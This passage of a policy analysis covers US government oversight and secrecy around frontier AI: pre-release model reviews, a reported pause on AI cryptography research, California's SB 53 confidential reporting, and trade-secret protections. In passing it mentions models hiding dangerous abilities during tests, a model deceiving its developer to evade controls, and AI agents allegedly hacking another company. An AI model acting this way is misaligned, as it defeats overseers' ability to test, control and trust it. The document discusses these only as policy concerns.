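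The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. In 1981, with only George Davida objecting, the group proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse.

Some cryptographers sent the NSA their papers, but the agency had no power over those who didn't, and the arrangement did little about research abroad. It faded as the field grew and businesses came to need strong encryption for their own data.

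Voluntary review might work better for frontier AI at first, because a few large labs do much of the most sensitive research and already talk to the government. They also have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret. It would work less well for university researchers, whose careers depend on publishing, and it would not stop a foreign lab from publishing the same result.

### Effects without a court order

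A government request can be enough to change a publication. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* not to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine changed the article and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. It could have fought the request, as *The Progressive* later did. An AI lab with government contracts would have even more reason to comply.

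Researchers can lose credit for their work when publication is delayed, as Keith Brueckner of KMS Fusion found when government scientists published first. A young AI researcher in that position could also lose a job offer, because employers would not be allowed to read the paper and judge it.

Authors can sometimes publish sooner by leaving out details, as KMS Fusion did when it announced its fusion neutrons, but this makes their results harder to check. For AI safety, the missing details may be the most useful part. If a lab reported that its model hid dangerous abilities during tests but could not say which tests, other labs would know they might have the same problem but not how to look for it.

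Secrecy can also keep experts from correcting mistakes. After a Soviet nuclear test in August 1953, newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had exploded a hydrogen bomb. The design was less advanced, but secrecy rules kept American scientists from telling the public. If a rumor exaggerated what a foreign AI model could do, cleared researchers who knew better might have to stay silent while politicians called for a faster race.

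Researchers who are unsure of the rules may leave out more than the law requires. Court decisions are unlikely to give them much guidance on what they may safely publish. Mark and Scher note that the government rarely prosecutes leaks of Restricted Data, partly because a trial could reveal more secrets, and that agencies often handle leaks through internal investigations and penalties instead.

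## The secret US reviews of 2026

In 2026, the US government began reviewing frontier models before their release. Later that year, according to anonymous sources, it also asked labs to pause some of their research on cryptography. No public record shows that officials formally classified a lab's own work in either case, but outsiders have learned little more than they would have if the work were classified.

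### Testing agreements with CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI had each already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, access to major new models for testing before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not include every frontier lab or provide for informing the public about the testing.

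The agreements also gave labs little assurance about what the government would do next. Commerce Department agencies reportedly approved Anthropic's Fable 5 only days before the department restricted it on June 12.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the White House began work on a more formal review. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. They have to consult NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

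The agencies must develop a classified benchmark to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting CISA and White House advisers, but does not need their agreement. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was weak at hacking would not be covered, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or was automating a lab's research.

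The order then calls for the agencies to design a voluntary framework that would let developers ask whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered model. Developers could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and could choose those partners together with officials.

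The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. If a lab gave agencies a model on September 1, hospitals and banks might get it on October 1, and ordinary customers some time after that.

#### Protection for what labs hand over

The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. This is more protection than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill offers, but the order leaves the details to the framework. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so if an official leaked a model's design, the lab would have to rely on trade secret law or any agreement it had signed.

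The Congressional Research Service expects that participating labs could face more probing questions about their models' design, training data, and behavior when testers attacked them. It warns that federal computers holding the answers could become targets.

#### No licensing power

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway. The order invokes no particular statute, and courts would quickly block a permit system without statutory backing.

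According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary review system could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part, if agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### How a request became an approval

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos. Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that officials had asked it to start with a small group of partners. It had told the government who those partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

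On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The request is confirmed because OpenAI announced it, but the wording of the green light comes from a news report. OpenAI apparently needed no license, but it waited almost two weeks for officials to agree.

Critics quickly called this licensing. In August, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the Fable order was an implicit threat to every other lab. Adam Conner, who wrote it and runs technology policy at the liberal think tank, is certain that OpenAI noticed how Anthropic was treated. OpenAI did not give that as its reason, but it is unlikely to have ignored an order that had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

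The same criticism came from the right. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, said the order was in practice an involuntary preapproval system. Ten days earlier, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, had suggested that the "chaotic" ban on foreign users of Fable might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

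Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS. He said the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve. A classified benchmark might answer part of this complaint by giving officials test results to argue about, but outsiders would not know whether officials had followed those results.

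### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies until August 1 to finish the framework. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration completed it in early August and declined to make it public. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the government and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticized an "ad-hoc" strategy. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for information about the framework.

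The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to the document. Participating labs have presumably read the terms that apply to them. It is much less clear whether the terms have been read by smaller developers or by the members of Congress who would have to decide whether to replace the framework with a law.

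Conner also asks whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters most for Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. The executive order provides for the US government to receive a covered model before any other trusted partner. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, it could wait up to 30 days while American agencies test the model. Those agencies would then have to judge the model without the British results, and the institute would have less time to find problems before launch.

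#### Reasons for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Suppose one test asks a model to break into a copy of a power grid's control software, using a flaw the operators have not yet fixed. If the NSA published the test, attackers would learn about the flaw. Labs could also train their models on the published questions.

A published threshold would reveal less, but it could still help attackers. If officials announced that a model counts as dangerous once it can defeat a certain kind of defense, criminals would know which defense the NSA considers weakest and which abilities to look for in the models they could get. A lab might also keep a model just below the threshold to avoid a review.

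These arguments don't apply to most of the rules for the review. An attacker would gain nothing from knowing how long agencies may keep a model, how they select trusted partners, which officials can see the model, or how a lab can contest a designation. The government could publish those rules and keep the tests and the threshold classified.

VandeHei (2026) of Axios takes a more favorable view in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calling the secret reviews "smart, proactive thinking" and saying that only the NSA has the technical skill and staff to test the best models. That is a reason to let the NSA do the testing, but it does not explain why the framework has to be secret.

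#### Standards, favoritism and large labs

In the Center for American Progress article, Conner accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Mythos similarly. He objects that the president can restrict a model in secret, without a public standard or explicit authority from Congress.

Without a standard, nobody outside the process can tell whether officials treat two companies alike. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" before an election and refusing the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps one the president's family had invested in, or secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. Conner does not claim that any of this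 has happened, but the public would have no reliable way to find out if it did.

Secrecy probably helps the largest labs too. A company whose staff talk to the NSA every week can learn roughly what the threshold is, even if nobody shows it the number. A start-up training its first powerful model might not know whom to call, or whether to tell its investors to expect a month's delay.

Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and write the rules itself. The president would get a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, and would have to disclose any use of that power. Courts could review the decision, and Congress might be able to override it.

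#### Reports of further interventions

The government may have stopped more models than the public knows about. VandeHei reported on December 6 that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not identify the models, the companies or his sources. Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 could account for much of the pulling back he describes. His one unsourced sentence is not enough to establish an outright rejection, which would be new and hard to reconcile with the order's statement that it created no permit requirement.

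### What officials and labs have confirmed about cryptography

The second case involves flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The government was the first to acknowledge them. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies did not see an immediate and widespread threat.

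The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand a future quantum computer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to find and remove several other cryptographic methods, including some that websites widely use. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice.

The announcement came two days after Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found this work interesting but not a practical threat. Many people confused the published work with the secret findings, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official saying that people did not have to hoard food.

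Anthropic and OpenAI then issued a joint statement on December 5, confirming that they had discovered the flaws and saying that the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to keep the models they sell and the ones they use internally from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement does not mention a pause in research.

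#### How much the warnings revealed

Neither the government nor the labs named the affected methods. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted a short statement late on December 3 that named no algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that this silence left the public to work from scraps. According to his account:

- Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that the flaws affect both RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods in today's web encryption.
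- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA wanted removed. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
- The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice and called the matter a long-term priority, not an emergency.

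Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. If the best known attack on a code needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps and someone finds one that needs 2<sup>100</sup>, cryptographers might call the code broken, although no existing computer could carry out the new attack. This could reconcile a report of a broken curve with official assurances that nobody is in immediate danger.

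Valsorda's method shows why such a secret is hard to keep. The owners of vulnerable systems need to know what to replace, but any list precise enough to help them would also help an attacker find weaknesses. The government could delay the list, but that would also delay the owners.

Soghoian believes that the experts who know the details are "sworn to secrecy" and risk losing access to further information if they speak, but he provides no documents to support this. If he is right, officials and labs have kept a group of independent scientists quiet, possibly without classifying anything, because few cryptographers would want to be shut out of the biggest event in their field.

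### The reported request to pause

The labs apparently began making disclosures months before the public heard of them. VandeHei reports that private talks had been under way since the summer, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. By his account, the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA was alarmed, and the administration asked the labs to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

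Reuters gave more detail in a December 6 exclusive, which Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had effectively stopped in November. One of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

The accounts differ on whether all three labs complied, which VandeHei could not determine. They agree that the request was made, as did an earlier New York Times report about OpenAI and Anthropic. It is therefore quite likely that the request was made, though the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement.

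Altman came closest to a public confirmation. In a podcast episode broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when". He called encryption a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. He did not confirm that OpenAI had paused anything, and his remarks do not amount to support for similar control over other AI research.

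### Proposed clearances and a first look

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering three further measures and has shown its proposals to AI companies. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Labs would have to give the NSA a first look at any significant findings in AI-assisted code-breaking. They would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, which Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to do.

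These proposals could change or disappear. Geo News reports that Reuters could not determine whether the NSA wants formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. If the government required clearances, this would be its strictest restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when it tried and failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption.

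A clearance requirement would conflict with the labs' schedule. At recent processing speeds, a Top Secret clearance that a lab requested on January 1, 2027 would arrive around the start of September, but Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards by the end of June. Unless officials granted temporary eligibility, the labs would have to do that work with the few people who already had clearances.

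Most researchers who are not US citizens would be excluded. One of Reuters' sources said that some could lose access to their own work if officials classified it. Labs would have to seek exemptions or give the research to American staff.

The voluntary review of cryptography papers that followed the disputes of the late 1970s is a milder precedent for the proposed first look, because authors were still free to publish. A lab that had to report a finding before telling anyone else would be in a weaker position than those authors, especially if the NSA had no deadline to reply.

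### Whether slowing research would help

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued against slowing research in an essay published on December 4. She favors careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The next day, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in the statement that described their cooperation with the government. They added that people come to trust a system after repeated attempts to break it have failed.

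That point applies to the new post-quantum standards. The government wants everyone to adopt these methods quickly, and confidence in them depends on skilled people having tried and failed to break them. If the best American models stop looking for flaws in cryptography, the world could switch to encryption that researchers have tested less thoroughly than they might have, and the labs' pause would have weakened the defense the government recommends.

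The NSA's reported worry also deserves some weight. The labs may not be able to keep out a determined intelligence service, and a pause would prevent the theft of findings they have not yet made. But its value depends on how long it would keep a rival from making the same discovery. One of Reuters' sources noted that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If a rival's models can find the flaws three months later, a pause protects very little. It would delay a rival longer if the search needs enormous computing power, as VandeHei's account suggests, because Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips.

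Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. His prediction seems right over several years but less certain over the few months that owners need to replace their most important systems. A short pause on developing working attacks, with a fixed end date, would be easier to defend than an open-ended halt that also stops labs from testing the replacements.

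### The legal authority behind each step

Officials relied on a specific legal power only once.

| Government step | Date | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Review of covered frontier models | June 2 | Executive order that cites no specific statute; participation is voluntary |
| Restrictions on Fable and Mythos | June 12 | Export controls |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | June 26 | None cited publicly; OpenAI described a request |
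| Unpublished framework | Early August | The June 2 executive order |
| Pause in cryptography research | Reportedly by October or November | None reported; sources describe a request |
| Clearances and first look | Under consideration in December | Unknown |

On December 5, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, commented on the cryptographic findings by saying that frontier companies must act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on September 29. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. A company that broke the accord would embarrass itself and annoy the administration, but would not obviously break a law.

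The government would find it harder to base a clearance requirement on requests and promises. Classification is the most natural basis, but the labs found these flaws in their own models' work, which the government does not normally own or control. The labs' close cooperation with the government since then may have weakened that defense, because officials could argue that later research drew on any classified information NSA staff gave the labs.

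Contracts would cover only some of the labs, since the Pentagon's agreements on classified AI work exclude Anthropic. Export controls could apply to all three labs within hours, as the Fable order did to Anthropic, but they would not require anyone to hold a clearance. Congress could pass a new law, but one that barred researchers from publishing mathematics would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

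No lab has tested any of these limits in court over its cryptography research. A request is hard to challenge because the government can reply that the company agreed.

### Whether labs will disclose again

The harsh treatment of Anthropic in June did not stop labs from coming forward. If VandeHei's dates are right, three of them took their cryptographic findings to the government in the months around or after the Fable order. They had good reason to, because no lab could replace the world's encryption alone, and banks and hospitals take a warning from the NSA more seriously than one from a company that sells AI. VandeHei reports that all three companies welcomed the NSA's public guidance, which came sooner than they expected.

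But cryptography may be an unusually favorable case. The labs lost little business by revealing the flaws, and they needed the government's help. A lab that discovered a cheaper way to train models, or found that its next product could evade its own safeguards, would have more to lose and less to gain from disclosure. It would also know that OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 in advance and then had to delay the model's broad launch.

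Researchers already have more to lose from disclosure. Reuters' sources say AI researchers and cryptographers are frustrated at being at a standstill just when the subject matters most. A foreign researcher who might lose access to a project once the company reports it has a reason to describe a result cautiously to managers, or to work on something else.

Labs may also hold back some disclosures because the NSA receives them. The agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so it could use a flaw that a lab reports as a danger. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use, and concedes that only people with access to classified information can answer. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws that it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably does not cover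 attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. To its credit, the NSA did warn the public in this case.

Labs could also respond by testing less. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. If testing leads to a report and then a pause of unknown length, a competitor that never runs the tests can keep working. Asking every major lab to pause would reduce this advantage, but Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would include this, and the agency has no comparable influence over labs abroad.

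## Keeping disclosures confidential without classifying them

Federal agencies hold many unclassified business secrets, such as drug manufacturing processes and the security plans of power companies. Several laws limit who may read this material and punish officials who leak it. Most of these laws restrict only the people who receive the information, so a lab that reported a training method under such a law could keep using the method and publish it later.

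### Four kinds of protection

The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Before that ruling, many courts also required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A lab's unpublished computing budget should easily pass the newer test.

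The exemption lets an agency withhold a document but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Before releasing a report, an agency normally has to notify the company, which can sue to block the release. But the Act does not cover most government contractors, and it does not require background checks for the officials who read the secrets.

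Congress created Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) in 2002 to encourage companies to tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. PCII is exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and the government cannot use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith. A lab could probably use PCII to report that its model had found a way into a grid's control software. The lab could not use it for a report that an agency had legally compelled, because PCII covers only voluntary submissions.

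The controlled unclassified information (CUI) program sets common rules for marking, storing and sharing sensitive government information. They apply only where another law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection, and the CUI label alone does not exempt a document from public records requests. The rules exclude information that a company keeps on its own systems and did not get from the government or create for it. An agency could therefore mark its copy of a lab's report as CUI without restricting the lab's copy.

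Safeguards Information is the closest of the four to classification. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it mainly for the details of how nuclear plants protect themselves against attack. To read it, people need an FBI criminal history check and a wider background check, but not a clearance or US citizenship. The rules also bind the company that wrote the information, so a plant's operator cannot publish its own security plan. Congress limited this category to nuclear security, so similar protection for AI lab disclosures would require a new law.

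| Category | Who may see it | Vetting | Penalty for a leak | Submitter's freedom to use and publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Officials who need it for their work | None required | Up to one year in prison and loss of the job, for federal employees | Full |
| PCII | Trained users with a need to know | No clearance; readers outside the federal government sign a nondisclosure agreement | Up to one year in prison and loss of the job, for federal employees | Full |
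| CUI | Anyone with a lawful government purpose, unless a specific law is stricter | None of its own | Discipline, plus any penalty in the underlying law | Full for the submitter's own copy |
| Safeguards Information | People with a need to know | Fingerprints, criminal history and background check | Civil fines; up to two years in prison for a willful violation, or 20 if meant to harm the country or help a foreign one | May use it, but must protect it and cannot publish it |

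A disclosing lab would want careful vetting of readers and no restrictions on itself, but none of these categories provides both. Congress could do so by requiring officials who read AI reports to pass the nuclear industry's background checks, without restricting the labs' own copies. Executive Order 14409 leaves the choice of protections to an unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government has adopted a similar arrangement.

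### California's confidential reports

California already requires AI labs to report confidentially to a state government that has no power to classify information. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

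Each of these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model providing expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

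SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires Cal OES to let only staff with a specific need to know read the labs' summaries, and exempts the summaries from the state's public-records law. Labs file them through an online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also offers to the public for reporting incidents. SB 53 doesn't require background checks for the state employees who read the summaries. It sets fines of up to $1 million for labs that break the rules but no penalty for an employee who leaks a report, although other state laws might apply.

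Legislators chose this confidentiality as a compromise. According to a California Assembly analysis, they removed the internal risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and required labs to send confidential summaries instead. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

#### What the reports leave out

Under SB 53, a lab could tell officials in a summary that it had considered whether an internal model might escape its control. It would not have to reveal how much of its research is done by AI, how it divides its computing power or which training methods it uses. The state therefore receives less commercially sensitive information than many federal proposals would require, which makes its lighter security easier to justify.

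Labs must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if they have already caused injury, death or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the lab might not have to report it.

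In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its testing environments and withheld information from regulators. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the main claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. If the allegations are true, a confidential portal was not enough to get OpenAI to share what it knew with regulators.

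*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, likewise argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Labs design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check the claims. The report also calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, which suggests that the checking is less developed than the reporting.

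#### Conflict with federal action

SB 53 remains in force despite federal efforts to displace state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge those laws in court. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) calls California the state the order hit hardest, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

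In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, expects that no such measure will pass without bipartisan support. Rubio-Licht wrote in mid-November that Congress had still not agreed on a federal framework.

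OpenAI's plan would also displace state laws. Khan's commentary on the plan warns that if Congress displaced SB 53 before CAISI had working tests and standards, the state reports would stop and nothing would replace them for years.

A federal agency could weaken the state reports without waiting for Congress. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the NSA tested a lab's internal model under a contract that forbade sharing the results, the lab could argue that it had to omit them from its summary to California. A classified federal channel might then reduce what the state learns about the models that worry federal officials most.

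SB 53 also lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. The clause does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk, so it is unclear whether California could share those. The Office of Emergency Services can also let labs satisfy the incident rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

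California may soon require more of AI labs. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a press release from November 18, sets out proposals for independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. Labs would also have to be more open about their use of AI to automate AI research. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026).

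New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. If each state collected detailed reports on automated research, foreign spies could target the state with the weakest security. A need-to-know rule without vetting may be adequate for California's present summaries, but it would be weak protection for the reports the new proposals could produce.

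### When the government has to pay

A lab might also worry that officials will give its secrets to a competitor, or use them in a way that helps one. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets that a company had submitted to a regulator.

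Pesticide makers had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before they could sell their products. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing its data. The law let the EPA publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products, which could save those competitors the cost of their own studies. The Court held that the data was property to the extent that state law protected it as a trade secret. Whether Monsanto was entitled to payment depended on what federal law had promised when the company submitted each set of data:

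- **Before October 22, 1972:** the law made no promise about how the EPA would use or disclose the data, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy. No payment was due.
- **From October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978:** companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA promised not to disclose the marked data or use it for a competitor's application without consent. Breaking this promise could be a taking that required compensation.
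- **After September 30, 1978:** a new law told companies in advance how the EPA could use and disclose their data. Monsanto accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides, so no payment was due.

The Trade Secrets Act was already in force in the earliest period, but the Court did not treat it as a promise of confidentiality to Monsanto. An AI lab that relied on the Act alone could therefore have a weak claim. A law or agreement stating that officials will not publish the lab's methods or use them to help a rival would protect it much better. Monsanto also could not stop the EPA from using its data and had to seek payment afterward. That remedy would do little for a lab whose competitors already had its method.

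Congress might try to avoid paying compensation by warning labs in advance that it will publish what they submit. This would work best if labs got something in return, such as permission to release a dangerous model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for the seller's property. A lab that must report because it trains large models would therefore have a better claim to compensation than one that reports to get a license.

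Labs have begun to make such arguments in court. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* describes a constitutional challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI argues in part that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this claim because its internal-use summaries stay confidential and developers may omit trade secrets from the documents they publish.

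*Monsanto* does not settle whether classifying a lab's method is a taking. The EPA's use of the data threatened to give Monsanto's secrets to competitors, whereas classification could stop a lab from using its own secret. The lab might argue that this is just as much a taking, but no decision directly addresses the question.

### Terms that would protect a lab

A lab that enters a classified channel could ask for five protections. A contract with the receiving agency could provide some of them immediately, but it would not bind agencies that had not signed it. If the government broke the contract, the lab could sue and usually win money, but not a court order requiring the government to comply. A president could add several of the protections to Executive Order 13526, although a successor could remove them.

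| Protection | What a contract can supply | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Submission transfers no ownership or control | The agency's agreement that the lab did not produce the report for the government | A rule that binds every agency and future presidents |
| Earlier and independent work stays free | A record of what the lab already knew before each briefing | Protection from other agencies' claims, and a change to the Invention Secrecy Act |
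| Officials classify only what the government adds | Separate documents for the lab's report and the government's analysis | A ban on classifying the lab's original text |
| Decisions have deadlines, written reasons and an appeal | Deadlines and reasons from the agency that signs | Automatic release after a missed deadline, and review by a court |
| The government compensates losses | A fixed payment from money the agency already has | An open-ended right to compensation |

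The agreement on ownership would remove the main argument for classifying a report, which is that the lab produced it for the government. It should also cover the lab's answers to follow-up questions, because answers written at an agency's request might otherwise count as produced for the government.

Proving that work is independent takes more effort. Before each classified briefing, a lab could compute a digital fingerprint of its research files and give only the fingerprint to the agency. If officials later claimed that a paper drew on the briefing, the lab could produce the earlier draft and show that its fingerprint matched. This would not protect ideas researchers had after the briefing. For those, the lab would need to keep briefed employees away from the relevant projects, or persuade the government to reverse the burden of proof, so that officials had to show which classified fact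 the paper contained. The reversal would matter most to a cleared lab, which otherwise has to protect its own research while officials decide whether it is classified.

Keeping classified and unclassified material in separate documents takes little effort and would prevent many disputes. If officials put their classified comments in an annex instead of in the lab's report, uncleared engineers can keep working from the report.

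The rules should specify what happens when an agency misses a classification deadline, because the agency may otherwise lose nothing by missing it. A reasonable rule would give officials 30 days to identify the exact passages they wanted to classify and explain the expected damage. If they did not reply, the disclosure would stay unclassified. The lab could appeal any classification to a judge, with a cleared lawyer to argue against secret evidence. Uncleared researchers should also be able to submit technical arguments, even if they could not see the government's reply, because they often know whether a result is already obvious to everyone in the field.

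Compensation is the hardest protection to get by contract, because federal law generally forbids agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided. The amount would also be difficult to calculate. If a method cut a lab's training costs by $500 million a year and classification stopped the lab from using it, the lost savings would be a reasonable starting point. But that figure would leave out any customers the lab might have lost to a competitor that discovered the method a month later and never reported it. A statute could set a formula in advance, and the trouble inventors have had collecting under the Invention Secrecy Act suggests that it should.

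### A two-track design

These protections would work better if officials classified very little in the first place. Under a two-track design, everything a lab submitted would be confidential by default, and officials could classify only the items on a short list written in advance. The list might contain:

- working details of an unrepaired flaw in systems that many people depend on
- details that would substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction
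- intelligence and secret test material that the government adds

Every classification of a lab's own information would end on a set date unless officials justified renewing it. The list would also need legal authority, since the government normally does not own or control what a lab discovers. A lab could agree by contract to give up control of a particular item, but a rule for unwilling labs would need a statute and would face the First Amendment's limits on prior restraint.

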